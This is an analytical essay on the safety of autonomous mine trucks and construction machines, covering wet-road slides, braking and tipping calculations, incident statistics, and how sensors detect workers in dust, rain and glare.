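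### Ten slides on wet roads

The Jimblebar incident was one of a series. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a review funded by the American workplace safety institute NIOSH, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) examined the Western Australian regulator's public incident summaries from January 2010 to May 2021. They found 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks, and in ten of them a truck lost traction on a wet road. All of these were programmed trucks too.

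Mine roads can be slippery even without rain, because mines spray them to keep dust down. In February 2016, a driverless truck slid on a road that a water truck had just sprayed. The driverless truck left its lane, steered back and held the lane for about 45 metres, then left it again. That triggered a hard stop, and the truck slid another 20 metres and came to rest about 4 metres outside its lane.

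In July 2017 an empty truck was descending a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. It braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane. Then it strayed from its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and it slid sideways into a windrow, the bank of earth along the edge of a mine road. Investigators initially blamed overwatering. Engineers who analysed the truck's data concluded that the truck had "operated as designed".

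The timings in that summary allow a rough estimate of the grip. The event lasted 9 seconds, of which the last 4 followed the emergency braking. If the ramp sloped at a steady 7 degrees, slowing from 47 to 9 km/h in 5 seconds required an average friction coefficient of about 0.34. Slowing from 9 km/h to a standstill in 4 seconds required only about 0.19, and less if the windrow did some of the stopping. The truck therefore slowed more quickly before the emergency braking than after it. The road may have been slicker at that spot, but the estimate also fits a comment in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) that emergency braking may not be the best response once a truck is already sliding. Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip, and a locked wheel has almost none left for steering.

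In May 2018, a third truck slid down a waste ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. In its summary, the regulator attributed the rollover to the truck sliding from wet ground onto dry. A truck can slide sideways over slick mud without tipping, but when it reaches dry ground, the tyres grip while the body keeps moving, and the truck can roll.

Two of the ten slides ended in a collision, both with another driverless vehicle. In the second collision, in February 2020, a truck ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain.

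### Braking distance on a downgrade

On a slope, the tyres can hold a truck of mass *m* back with a force of at most μ*mg* cos θ, where μ is the friction coefficient, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the slope. Gravity pulls the truck downhill with a force of *mg* sin θ. Only the difference slows it down. The mass cancels, which gives a braking distance from speed *v* of

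$$d = \frac{v^2}{2g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)}$$

The next table applies this to a truck travelling at 40 km/h.

| Friction coefficient | Level road | 10% downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (firm and dry) | 10 m | 13 m |
| 0.4 | 16 m | 21 m |
| 0.3 | 21 m | 32 m |
| 0.2 (wet and slick) | 31 m | 63 m |
| 0.15 | 42 m | 126 m |
| 0.1 | 63 m | does not stop |

Cutting grip to a third triples the stopping distance on a level road, but makes it five times as long on the downgrade, because gravity uses up a fixed amount of the grip. Near the bottom of the table, even a small drop in grip, from 0.2 to 0.15, adds 63 metres. All these distances start when the brakes take hold, and each second of delay before that adds 11 metres.

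If the control software assumes a friction of 0.6 and starts to brake 13 metres before the point where the truck has to stop, but the true figure is 0.2, the truck passes that point at 36 km/h, having lost hardly any speed. To stop within 13 metres on the wet surface, it would have to start braking at 18 km/h. The truck would hit whatever was there even if its steering and obstacle detection worked perfectly.

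Software can't easily correct the assumption, because normal driving provides little information about grip. Holding a steady speed down a 10% slope takes a friction coefficient of just 0.1, averaged over all the wheels, so the wheels turn the same way whether the road offers 0.2 or 0.6. The difference appears when the truck has to brake hard and needs the extra grip.

Empty trucks have less grip to spare on a descent. A haul truck on a long descent usually controls its speed by braking its rear wheels, which carry roughly half the weight of an empty truck and two thirds of a loaded one. An empty truck's rear wheels therefore need a friction coefficient of about 0.2 just to hold a steady speed. The truck that slid at Jimblebar and the one on the curved ramp were both empty.

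In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) studied a mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar. When drivers there saw the rain getting heavier, they slowed down and warned each other about bad stretches by radio. The driverless trucks had traction control but could not "see" a wet road, and they relied on people to set a lower speed limit for the affected area.

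Haight and Burgess-Limerick don't know whether driverless trucks slide more often than trucks with drivers. They think an alert, experienced driver would possibly, perhaps even probably, recognise the conditions and adjust.

### When the stop causes the slide

The trucks' own safety functions set off some of the slides at the mine Pascoe and colleagues studied. A truck that lost its network connection stopped immediately, and often left its lane while stopping. A truck that suddenly detected an object braked hard, even for a tumbleweed, because the system could not tell tumbleweeds from vehicles. In the early days, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone at 60 km/h braked immediately to the new limit, which could also make it slide.

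These reactions are sensible on a dry, level road, but they demand a lot of grip, and a wet ramp provides little. A designer could make the truck brake more gently when the road may be wet, but it would then take longer to stop and need a longer clear stretch ahead at all times. The only real solution is to drive more slowly before anything happens, which again depends on knowing that the road is wet.

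The mine could detect slippery roads without measuring friction on every truck. Rain gauges could trigger a lower speed limit automatically, water trucks could report where they have sprayed, and wheel slip on one truck could trigger a lower speed for the trucks behind it. It would also help to run the fleet at its wet-road speed until someone confirmed that the road was dry. If someone then forgot a procedure, the mine would lose some production, whereas at Jimblebar the failure to apply one left the trucks at full speed in the rain.

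### Bad weather in the code of practice

Western Australia already had official guidance on driverless mining when the trucks collided. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), covers surface and underground mines and quarries, except underground coal mines. A mine may meet its legal duties by other methods that are at least as safe, but a court can use the code as evidence of what the industry knew about a hazard.

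The code's main advice on weather is to "cease operations during adverse weather", which it gives as an example of how to avoid a risk altogether. It also tells mines to build roads to the system maker's requirements, including those for surface and gradient, and lists changing the route or lowering the speed as further controls. After the collision, Mining Technology pointed out that the code has no specific guidance for heavy rain beyond the general phrase "adverse weather".

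A site manager needs to know how many millimetres of rain in an hour count as adverse, who decides at 11 pm, and how long after the rain stops the trucks may go back to full speed. An operational design domain would have to define these rules, with numbers for the limits. The code doesn't set them, and it would be hard for any general code to do so, since the same shower can leave one road firm and make another slippery. The mine has to work out the numbers for its own roads.

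Under the code, a system should also shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails. A stricter requirement is that the controls should be at least as safe as those at a conventional mine, even when the trucks lose communication. A truck that loses its network on a wet ramp, shuts down as required and slides out of its lane does not meet that stricter requirement.

### How an excavator tips over

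A crawler excavator travels at walking pace, so it rarely needs much distance to stop. On a slope, it is harder to keep balanced because its center of gravity shifts every time the arm moves.

Take a typical machine of 22 tonnes, standing across a slope with its arm stretched out downhill. It will tip about its downhill track. The body and counterweight hold it down, while the arm and the soil in the bucket pull it over. It stays upright as long as

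$$m_b(x_b\cos\theta - h_b\sin\theta) > m_a(x_a\cos\theta + h_a\sin\theta) + m_s(x_s\cos\theta + h_s\sin\theta)$$

The letters *b*, *a* and *s* stand for body, arm and soil. Each *m* is a mass, each *x* its distance from the downhill track and each *h* its height above the ground. In this example, the body weighs 18 tonnes, and its centre of mass is 1.8 metres uphill of that track and 1.2 metres above the ground. The arm weighs 4 tonnes and is centred 2.8 metres downhill of the track. The bucket holds 1.8 tonnes of soil, about a cubic metre, 6.8 metres downhill of the track and 8 metres from the middle of the machine. The arm and soil are both 2 metres above the ground.

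| Sideways slope | Holding the machine down | Tipping it, arm out to 8 m | Tipping it, arm pulled in to 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 32.4 | 23.4 | 12.0 |
| 10 degrees | 28.2 | 25.1 | 13.9 |
| 15 degrees | 25.7 | 25.6 | 14.6 |

The figures are in tonne-metres. On a 15-degree slope, the machine is about to tip over with its arm stretched out, but it has a large stability margin with the arm pulled in to 5 metres.

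A sudden stop can also use up the margin against tipping. If the arm is lowering a full bucket and decelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the arm and soil briefly act as though they were 20% heavier. On the 10-degree slope, the tipping moment rises from 25.1 to about 30 tonne-metres, which exceeds the 28.2 holding the machine down, and the uphill track starts to lift. Whether the excavator rolls over depends on how long the jolt lasts. A protective stop that halts the arm as fast as possible to avoid hitting a person on foot could therefore tip the machine towards that person.

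A safety layer is still better suited to preventing tipping than sliding, because a tilt sensor, the joint angles and the oil pressure in the boom cylinders supply nearly everything needed to calculate balance. Mobile cranes already have limiters that block movements that would overload them. A similar device on an excavator could stop it from extending a full bucket downhill, even if the learned policy commanded it.

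The learned controllers from ETH Zurich cannot replace such a device. The 2022 soil-adaptive policy learned not to lift the machine, but only on flat ground. The later *ExT* network cannot do the calculation above because the machine's sideways tilt is not one of its inputs.

### At the edge of a trench

The tipping calculation assumes that the ground under the downhill track will hold. Beside a trench it may not.

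A simple model treats the failing wall as a wedge of clay that slides into the trench along a 45-degree plane. Along each metre of a trench of depth *H*, the wedge stays put while

$$2cH > \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma H^2 + Q$$

where *c* is the soil's cohesion, γ is its weight per cubic metre and *Q* is any load standing on the wedge. For a trench 3 metres deep in clay with a cohesion of 20 kilopascals and a weight of 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre, the left side is 120 kilonewtons and the soil's own weight is 81. The wall stands, with 39 kilonewtons per metre to spare, or about 4 tonnes.

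If the example excavator is parked alongside the trench on level ground, with its near track 0.8 metres from the edge, its far track is just behind the wedge. While the arm points along the trench, each track carries half the weight. The near track presses on the wedge with about 32 kilonewtons per metre, and the wall holds. When the arm swings out over the trench with a full bucket, most of the weight moves onto the near track, which raises the load on the wedge to about 53 kilonewtons per metre. The wall then fails, even though the excavator would be in no danger of tipping on firm ground.

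Rain can do the same without any machine. If water reduces the cohesion from 20 to 13.5 kilopascals, the wedge can no longer carry its own weight. Real ground has cracks, layers and old backfill that the model leaves out, so engineers use larger margins. The model still shows why a limiter that uses only the machine's own weights and angles would not detect the danger.

Keeping both tracks at least 3 metres from the trench edge would take them off the wedge, and a geofence could enforce that distance. The geofence would have to move as the trench grows, so the software would need the edge's current position.

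Driverless mine trucks tip waste at the edges of dumps, where a bank called a windrow is meant to stop them going over. According to Pascoe and colleagues, some of these trucks reversed over windrows that nobody had surveyed into the digital map. The sensors detected the bank at first, but because the map showed clear ground, an operator who saw no obstacle could override the warning. The truck then carried on towards its assigned tipping point. A building site is unlikely to have better maps than a large mine.

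### The case for taking the driver out

Despite the many slides, two accidents from 2018 are strong evidence against using drivers instead. In May, the driverless truck on the waste ramp rolled onto its cab side, with nobody in the cab. In August, a driver in Western Australia lost control of a fully loaded truck on a ramp with a gradient of 8 to 10%, hit a windrow and died.

According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*, the truck in the fatal accident reached 79 km/h on a ramp where the mine's limit for loaded trucks was 20 km/h. Its electric braking system cannot slow a loaded truck on a 10% slope once it is going faster than 25 km/h, and the recorded data show that the driver never applied the separate service brake. A programmed truck would probably have kept to 20 km/h. If it had crashed anyway, the mine would have lost the truck, but no driver would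 have been on board.

The best argument for automation is that an empty cab protects the person who would have sat in it, however badly the truck drives. Training, speed limits and seat belts all depend on someone doing the right thing on every shift. Safety engineers rightly rank removing people from a hazard above any rule about how to behave near it.

Holmes Safety Association's *Haul truck safety research* (2022) covers 91 fatal accidents from 2005 to 2018 that involved miners operating haul trucks. The operator's actions initiated 61% of them. The largest group, 49 accidents, involved the truck and its surroundings, such as a truck going over an edge. The person in the cab is usually most at risk in such an accident. In *Hazard prevention isn’t enough. Construction must automate and eliminate danger* (2026), Kleiner, who directs Virginia Tech's school of construction, wants construction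 to automate too. Kleiner considers some safety systems so risky that they will eventually fail.

Injuries at Jimblebar show the same pattern. The full paper by Pascoe and colleagues (*World Safety Journal*, 2022) lists 136 incidents in which a crewed truck's driver was hurt, many of them back, neck and shoulder injuries. For the driverless trucks, it lists three injured technicians. The paper's totals imply about 585,000 hours of crewed driving and 499,000 hours of driverless driving, so the injury rate fell from about 233 per million hours to 6.

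However, none of this requires a machine that makes its own decisions, because a remote-controlled machine also has an empty cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick expect remote control to get operators out of bulldozers on stockpiles, where the ground can give way, sooner than automation will.

### What the incident rates count

The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that automation makes a whole site safer. People cite four comparisons, which measure different things.

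| Comparison | Before, or crewed | After, or driverless | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimblebar, by type of truck | 968 | 866 | All haul truck incidents per million hours, July 2013 to June 2018 |
| Jimblebar, whole site | 589 | 51 | The same incidents for both types together, first year against last |
| Rio Tinto mines | 2.76 | 0.27 | Near-miss collisions per million truck hours, at different mines |
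| BHP mines | no rate given | 75% lower | Collisions at Jimblebar against BHP's crewed mines |

Both Jimblebar rows come from Pascoe and colleagues, who found 998 haul truck incidents in the mine's incident database, 566 with crewed trucks and 432 with driverless ones. The driverless trucks had about 11% fewer incidents per hour. With counts of this size, a gap that small could be due to chance.

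Driverless trucks also hurt far fewer people but had other incidents more often, and these two large differences nearly cancel out in the average. Excluding injuries to drivers and technicians, crewed trucks had about 735 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had about 860. Wet and slippery roads contributed to 116 of the driverless incidents, or 27%, while rough, wet or slippery roads contributed to 32 of the crewed ones. Per hour, driverless trucks had roughly four times as many of these incidents.

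Some of that excess may come from record-keeping. A driverless truck's system detects whenever the truck leaves its lane, while a driver who slips half a metre sideways and recovers may never report it. But counting only the incidents filed under safety would have made the driverless trucks look safer than they were. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the database for health and safety incidents, they missed many of the driverless ones because staff had filed them under "financial" impact.

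The fall of over 90%, by contrast, comes from comparing the entire site in the financial year 2014 with the entire site in 2018, including trucks with and without drivers. During those years the mine switched to driverless trucks, but it also expanded, and people learned how to work around the new system. The comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effects of those other changes.

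The last figure, 51 incidents per million hours, also seems wrong. Jimblebar had about 50 driverless trucks at the end of 2017. Running day and night for a year, they would log at most 438,000 hours, which at that rate would mean about 22 incidents. Yet the paper reports 432 driverless incidents over five financial years and describes the number as rising while crewed incidents declined. If it rose every year, the last year must have had at least 87 incidents, or about 200 per million hours. The rate would then have fallen by two thirds at most.

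The yearly rates do not fit the paper's overall average either. The average is 921 incidents per million hours, but the highest yearly rate is 858, and an average cannot be higher than every figure in it. The yearly rates must be based on a different count of hours or incidents. Haight and Burgess-Limerick repeat the fall of over 90% without mentioning the problem, as do Burgess-Limerick and colleagues in 2024. A substantial improvement at Jimblebar is plausible, but the 90% figure isn't safe to quote as a measure of it.

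The tenfold difference at Rio Tinto is the company's own figure. Most of its driverless mines are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that the driverless mines may differ from the others in more than automation. Rio Tinto's threshold for a near miss must also be much higher than Jimblebar's, because Pascoe and colleagues list 135 incidents in which a driverless truck detected a possible collision, about 270 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate. BHP's 75% is also a company figure, and it compares one mine with others.

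### From mine roads to building sites

Even a perfect comparison between mine trucks would make driverless machines look safer than they would be on a building site, because a mine changes its roads to suit them. It also controls who enters the driverless area. Vehicles inside carry equipment that broadcasts their position, or travel with an escort that does. Surveyors map the lanes, and the Western Australian code suggests separate roads for light vehicles. The driverless trucks' rate at Jimblebar reflects these arrangements as well as the trucks themselves.

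Some of the arrangements would help drivers too. Crewed trucks at Jimblebar had 74 incidents in which one truck failed to give way to another, while driverless trucks had none because the central system gives each stretch of road to one truck at a time. Traffic lights or an in-cab display might have prevented some of these incidents with drivers still in the trucks.

The technology works on a very large scale in these conditions. At Roy Hill, another Australian mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). By contrast, a contractor building a housing estate has a temporary track that turns to mud in a wet week, deliveries from drivers who have never seen the site, and no control room.

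The people at risk also differ. On a mine's haul road, the driver is often the only person near the truck, while many of the people near a machine on a building site are on foot. Removing the drivers from off-road machines could have prevented many of the 26 off-road vehicle deaths in American construction in 2023. It would not have helped the 65 workers killed on foot unless the machines were also better than human operators at detecting people and stopping in time.

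## Detecting a worker through dust, rain and glare

A driverless machine that works without a fence needs sensors to find the people around it. Engineers can choose among cameras, lidar, radar, thermal cameras and tags that workers wear. These rely on different physical signals, so conditions that blind one may hardly affect another.

### How each sensor detects a person

A camera records the light that a person reflects, and software searches the picture for human shapes. *Development of Field View Monitor 2* (Kiyota, Otsuki et al., 2020) describes such a system for Sumitomo excavators. A fast search picks out patches that might contain a head, and a slower one checks whether each patch looks human. Engineers trained both on sample pictures. The system only reports people and leaves the driving to the operator, so it isn't a learned control policy.

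Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Software then has to separate people from the ground, which Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues found hard on rough terrain when they adapted open-source driving software to a large dump truck (*Autoware in Construction*, 2026). Depending on its settings, the standard filter either treated bumps as obstacles or classed small obstacles such as rocks as ground. It might also miss a person lying down, who is no higher than a fair-sized rock. A newer filter distinguished a mannequin, a vehicle and some vegetation from the same kind of terrain.

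Cheaper lidars scan in a single flat plane, so they work better on a flat factory floor than on a slope. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes two such sensors, 0.8 metres above the ground, that detected the ground wherever the orchard sloped up ahead of them.

Radar also times echoes, but it uses radio waves, typically about 4 millimetres long in vehicle radars. The survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) reports that these waves pass almost undisturbed through fog and smoke, because the droplets and particles are so much smaller than the wavelength, and that fog and smoke affect lidar most. Most airborne dust is finer than a tenth of a millimetre, so the waves should pass through dust in the same way. Radar's picture is coarse, however, and may show that something is 6 metres away without showing whether it is a worker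 or a steel post.

A thermal camera records the heat a body gives off and needs no light. It works best when the background is colder than the person, but on a summer afternoon, sunlit ground can be as warm as a worker's clothes.

Workers can wear a small radio tag that a receiver on the machine detects at close range. The tag works in any weather, but the receiver detects only the tag, not the person, so it misses a delivery driver who isn't wearing one. Choe, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of sensing technology for the prevention of backover accidents*, doubted that everyone on a busy open site could be made to wear a tag.

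| Sensor | Dust | Rain | Mud on the sensor | Low sun | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Hides the person | Blurs the picture | Blocks the view | Dazzles, and adds hard shadows | Needs lamps |
| Lidar | Produces false echoes, then hides the person | Some false echoes, shorter range | Blocks the beam | Some noise | No effect |
| Radar | Very little effect | Slightly shorter range | Thick wet mud weakens the signal | No effect | No effect |
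| Thermal camera | Hides the person if dense | Cools clothing and lowers contrast | Blocks the view | Warms the background | No effect |
| Worn tag | No effect | Very little effect | Very little effect | No effect | No effect |

A splash of mud on the lens can hide the same patch of ground until somebody wipes it off, whereas a cloud of dust blows away.

### Lidar inside a dust cloud

Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017) made the basic measurements of lidar in dust in *When the Dust Settles*, testing a commercial sensor and comparing the shape of the returning pulses with theoretical predictions. They measured the density of the dust by transmittance, the share of light that gets through the cloud. Dust began to affect the readings once transmittance fell below about 71 to 74%, though this varied a good deal with conditions. The lidar could still measure the distance to a dark target at 6%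 transmittance, and to a retroreflective one (a surface that sends light straight back, like the strips on a safety vest) at 2%.

In a uniform dust cloud that lets 72% of the light through each metre, one metre of dust is just enough to disturb the lidar. After 8.6 metres only 6% of the light remains, which is the limit for detecting a dark target. After about 12 metres the lidar cannot detect a retroreflective target either. Between the first disturbance and these limits, the lidar could still measure a worker but may report the dust instead.

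Phillips and colleagues also found that when the lidar measured dust, it consistently measured the near edge of the cloud. A cloud can therefore look like a solid surface to the software, which explains why dust causes false stops. Because the error is regular, it is also easier to correct than random noise.

Otsuki and colleagues tried two corrections on their dump truck. The first was to change which echo the lidar kept, since a single laser pulse can produce several. Nearby dust filled the picture when the lidar kept the strongest echo, but the ground and the objects behind the dust showed up much better when it kept the last one. The second was to filter out faint points that don't belong to the ground. This can remove dust because its echoes were faint, while those from traffic cones and a mannequin behind it stayed bright. The team had to set the brightness threshold separately for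 each lidar because different models measure brightness on different scales.

The brightness filter might delete a worker along with the dust. In the same test, ground behind the dust also came back faint, so a worker in dark, muddy overalls behind a thicker cloud might fall below the threshold. The paper shows example scenes but gives no detection rate, so it establishes that the method can work but not how often it fails.

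Some test data excludes dust. *ShotcreteDepth* (2026) contains camera and lidar recordings from sites where crews spray concrete onto surfaces. A person marks the lidar points that fall on dust clouds, and the evaluation leaves them out. This is reasonable because an echo from dust doesn't give the true distance to any surface, but it makes a good score weak evidence of how well a system works inside a dust cloud.

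### Crouching, half-hidden and brightly dressed workers

Detectors also miss people in clear air. Hawthorne Cat, a Caterpillar dealer, warns on its *People Detection* page that a three-camera kit for excavators may miss people who are crouching or lying down. The kit can also fail during fast swings, in rain, snow or fog, and in low light, which by the dealer's account includes an overcast sky. The British contractor Balfour Beatty sets a much stricter requirement in its *Human Form Recognition Camera Specification* (2026), which calls for cameras to detect people at 0.1 lux, roughly the light of a full moon.

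Fast swings make people harder to detect because the cameras turn with the cab. At 11 turns a minute, the view rotates 66 degrees every second. If the system processes ten pictures a second, the minimum the Sumitomo engineers aimed for, a person 5 metres away appears to shift sideways by nearly 60 centimetres between pictures. The software has few pictures to find the person in, and some may be blurred.

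Kiyota and colleagues tested their detector on scenes with people about 2 metres from the camera. It missed almost nobody against plain backgrounds, but misses and false alarms both increased when the background contained shadows in the excavated ground, plants, other machines, or objects such as drums and benches. The paper gives no percentages. The detector searches for heads first, so it might also miss a worker whose head is behind a pipe.

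The best data on how clothing affects detection come from tests of cars. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. They drove each car at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. All three cars used cameras, and two also had radar.

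| Car | Trials | Trials ending in a collision | Response to the reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | Never slowed |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | Never slowed |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | Stopped in every trial but one |

The Mazda slowed for the same mannequin in plain black. The Honda did too, but only with street lighting or high beams. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline. They did not test strips on fluorescent material, which is how road workers wear them, and they note that this combination might not have the same effect.

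The American motoring organisation AAA tested clothing closer to what site workers wear. It dressed its mannequins in the high-visibility gear of roadside assistance crews, and the effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Even so, the share of night-time collisions that car systems avoided in AAA's tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

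These were cars, not construction machines, and the Subaru's record shows that the weakness isn't inherent in cameras. But on a site, a vest that makes a worker obvious to a colleague, and easier for a lidar to find in dust, may make the same worker harder for a particular camera system to recognise. Someone has to test that system with the clothing the crew actually wears.

Detecting workers is difficult partly because of the training data. The standard lidar detector in Otsuki and colleagues' software recognizes cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, and was trained mainly on data from public roads. Most public off-road recordings come from small vehicles, whose sensors capture a person from a different height and angle than those on a dump truck.

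### Missed people and false alarms

A detector can miss a person or report one who isn't there. Engineers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If the software needs less evidence before it reports a person, it will detect more crouching workers but also mistake more oil drums for people.

False alarms add up quickly and can make a site less safe. Three cameras taking ten pictures a second produce 864,000 pictures in an eight-hour shift. If the software wrongly finds a person in one picture in 10,000, that makes about 86 false alarms, or one every five or six minutes. If people actually come close five times in the same shift, about 95% of all alarms are false. Choe and colleagues warned that drivers might eventually ignore a radar that gives too many false alarms. On a driverless machine, each false alarm stops the work, which adds to the pressure to make the system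 less sensitive or turn it off.

Balfour Beatty wants external alarms that supervisors can silence near housing but operators can't, for instance because silencing them requires a passcode. It also wants a record every time someone silences one.

Field rates for either error on construction machines are very hard to find. Balfour Beatty requires a "detection accuracy above 95%", but this is a purchasing requirement, not a measurement from its sites, and the specification does not define accuracy. If it means detecting 19 of every 20 people who come close, a site with 200 approaches a day would have ten misses. If it means the share of pictures that the software judges correctly, the figure is nearly worthless, because a system that never reports anyone would be 99% accurate when people appear in only 1% of pictures.

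Balfour Beatty's cameras must upload an image of each detection. The firm plans to use software to flag detections that weren't people, which could soon provide a count of false alarms. The cameras upload nothing when they miss a person, so misses will stay uncounted unless somebody reviews the continuous footage that the machine also stores.

Controlled tests can measure how often a sensor misses a person, but they need many trials. Choe and colleagues had a man walk towards each sensor ten times across a grid of 30-centimetre cells, and called a cell reliable if the alarm sounded at least nine times. Even ten alarms in ten trials would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 26%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

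### Ten frames and one dust cloud

A single miss needn't matter much, because the camera takes another picture a tenth of a second later. Say a detector misses a person in 10% of frames (single pictures), and that the misses are independent, so that one failure makes the next no more likely. The chance of missing the person in all ten frames of one second is

$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001$$

or one in ten billion. On paper, this is a superb safety system.

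Real misses aren't independent. The frames share the same air, lens, sun and background, and the worker is probably still crouching in the same spot. If a dust cloud covers the worker for a share *d* of the time, each cloud lasts at least a second, and the detector misses a share *q* of frames in clear air, the chance of ten misses in a row is

$$P = d + (1-d)\,q^{10}$$

Adding frames reduces the second term almost to zero but does not change *d*. In the next table, every detector misses exactly 10% of frames overall.

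| Time when dust hides the worker | Frames missed in clear air | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 0% | 1 in 10 |

All four detectors would score 90% accuracy per frame. The detector in the third row performs better in clear air than the one in the first, but it is about 500 million times more likely to miss the worker for a whole second. Per-frame accuracy therefore can't show how safe a detector is unless the tester also reports how the misses cluster. A more useful figure is the share of approaches in which the system failed to detect the person in time, with dust, mud and low sun as common in the tests as they are on the site.

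False alarms also cluster. An oil drum that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so waiting for several detections in a row removes brief false alarms but not the drum. Waiting also delays the response, which matters near a swinging bucket.

### Remedies and their costs

Adding a different type of sensor makes it less likely that all the sensors fail at once. If dust blinds the camera and the lidar together 5% of the time, and a radar misses one person in five whether or not the air is dusty, adding the radar cuts the chance that every sensor misses a worker from 5% to 1%. A second camera would barely reduce it, because the same dust would blind both cameras.

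The number of false stops depends on how the software combines the sensors. If any one of them can stop the machine, their false alarms add up. Requiring two out of three to agree makes false stops much rarer, but in dust only the radar works, so it cannot stop the machine and its benefit is lost. A better rule would exclude a sensor from the vote while it is blinded, but the system would need a way to detect that.

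Adding sensors also adds setup work. Otsuki and colleagues point out that large dump trucks often arrive in pieces, so a crew has to check the alignment of every sensor on site. Existing methods for checking alignment tend to assume flat ground and overlapping fields of view, which a building site may not have.

Balfour Beatty requires a check for obstructed cameras and, by March 2027, fault messages that the operator must acknowledge before starting work. Such a check should detect a lens caked in mud, but it may miss a thin cloud or a smear over one corner.

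Another way to detect degraded lidar is to compare it with radar. The survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* describes a system that checks how well its lidar and radar readings overlap, and relies on stationary radar points when the lidar degrades. In dense smoke, simulated by deleting lidar scans, it tracked its own movement much better than lidar alone did. Real dust is harder to handle because it can return a false surface instead of nothing, as Phillips and colleagues showed. The system was also estimating its own position, which is easier with radar than recognising a worker.

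Once the software detects poor visibility, it can slow the machine down. This gives the sensors time to capture more frames and the worker more time to get away, and a dust cloud may clear before the machine arrives. *Development of a Predictive Safety Control Algorithm Using Laser Scanners for Excavators* describes a similar graded response. Its software estimates whether a worker is standing, walking, jogging or running, predicts the area the worker could reach, and rates the situation as safe, a warning or an emergency that calls for braking. The researchers tested the predictions with laser scanners but tested the excavator control only in simulation.

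Stopping until the air clears is the most cautious remedy on level ground, though stopping on a slope has its own dangers. It also slows the work, because the machine makes much of the dust itself. Song, Ong and colleagues report in *Autonomous Excavator System for Construction Automation* that a Baidu research excavator took about 24 seconds to dig and dump one bucket of soil in a trenching test. Waiting 5 seconds for the dust to settle after each dump would make every cycle about a fifth longer. Spraying the ground avoids the wait, but wet ground made several of the Australian mine trucks slide.

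### Caterpillar's warnings and a stop that nobody backs up

Most person detection on construction machines today supports a driver, and this kind is about to become much more common. In November, Caterpillar (2026) announced that it would make collision warning and collision mitigation standard on most of its new construction machines. The change takes effect throughout 2027 (The Construction Index, *Cat makes collision warning tech standard*, 2026). Until now the systems were options on selected models (RER, *Caterpillar Makes Advanced Safety Technologies Standard on Construction Equipment*, 2026).

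"Mitigation" covers functions ranging from alerts to automatic braking. Some configurations can block a movement or brake by themselves (Gribbins, 2026, *Caterpillar Makes Its Collision Warning Technology Standard. Other Brands Should Follow*). Caterpillar's medium wheel loaders offer Motion Inhibit, which keeps a stationary loader from setting off in reverse (Caterpillar, 2025). This function does intervene in the machine's movement, but holding a loader still is much easier than stopping one that is already moving. On asphalt rollers, radar alerts grow more intense as an object gets closer, and cameras distinguish people from objects (Waldschmidt, 2026, *Caterpillar Debuts New Collision Prevention Technology for Asphalt Compactors*).

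For crewed machines this is a good decision, because a warning that works most of the time is much better than none. Suppose the system misses one person in ten and an unaided driver misses one in fifty. If the two fail independently, they both miss only one person in 500. Dust makes the failures less independent because it blinds the driver too, but a driver who can't see knows it and can wait. The calculation also assumes that drivers keep looking around once they have a warning system.

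Without a driver, the same detector still misses one person in ten, and nothing catches the error. A false alarm now stops the machine, whereas before it only made the driver look up needlessly. A driver who hears no alarm can still look out of the window, but control software that receives no detection keeps the machine working, whether the area is empty or the lens is covered in mud.

Detection products and the rules for testing them are designed for machines with a driver. ISO (2017) treats object detection on earthmoving machines as a supplement to the operator's view, and its test standard, ISO 16001, covers how the systems warn the operator. Balfour Beatty wants its cameras to alert the operator "without interfering with machine operations", and still makes pedestrians responsible for staying out of the danger area until the operator or a signaller lets them in.

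Work on unattended stops is at an early stage, as the Baidu excavator shows. Planning software directs its movements, rather than a learned control policy. When Song and colleagues demonstrated it in Guangzhou in April 2023, it wasn't detecting obstacles as it drove, so they kept other vehicles and workers out of the area. They later added a lidar-based emergency stop and tested it by parking a wheel loader in the excavator's path. The excavator stopped about 2 metres short. In further tests, it stopped for objects as small as half a metre across. Song and colleagues report no tests with people and leave challenging weather to future work. The emergency stop also covers only the path ahead while the excavator drives, so it wouldn't protect someone beside a swinging arm.

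A stop of this kind belongs in the safety layer. But if that layer must recognise a crouching worker in a camera image, it probably contains a trained network too, which makes it about as hard to assess as a learned policy. A system using radar or lidar can avoid part of this problem by stopping the machine for any object, but then it also stops for every spoil heap.

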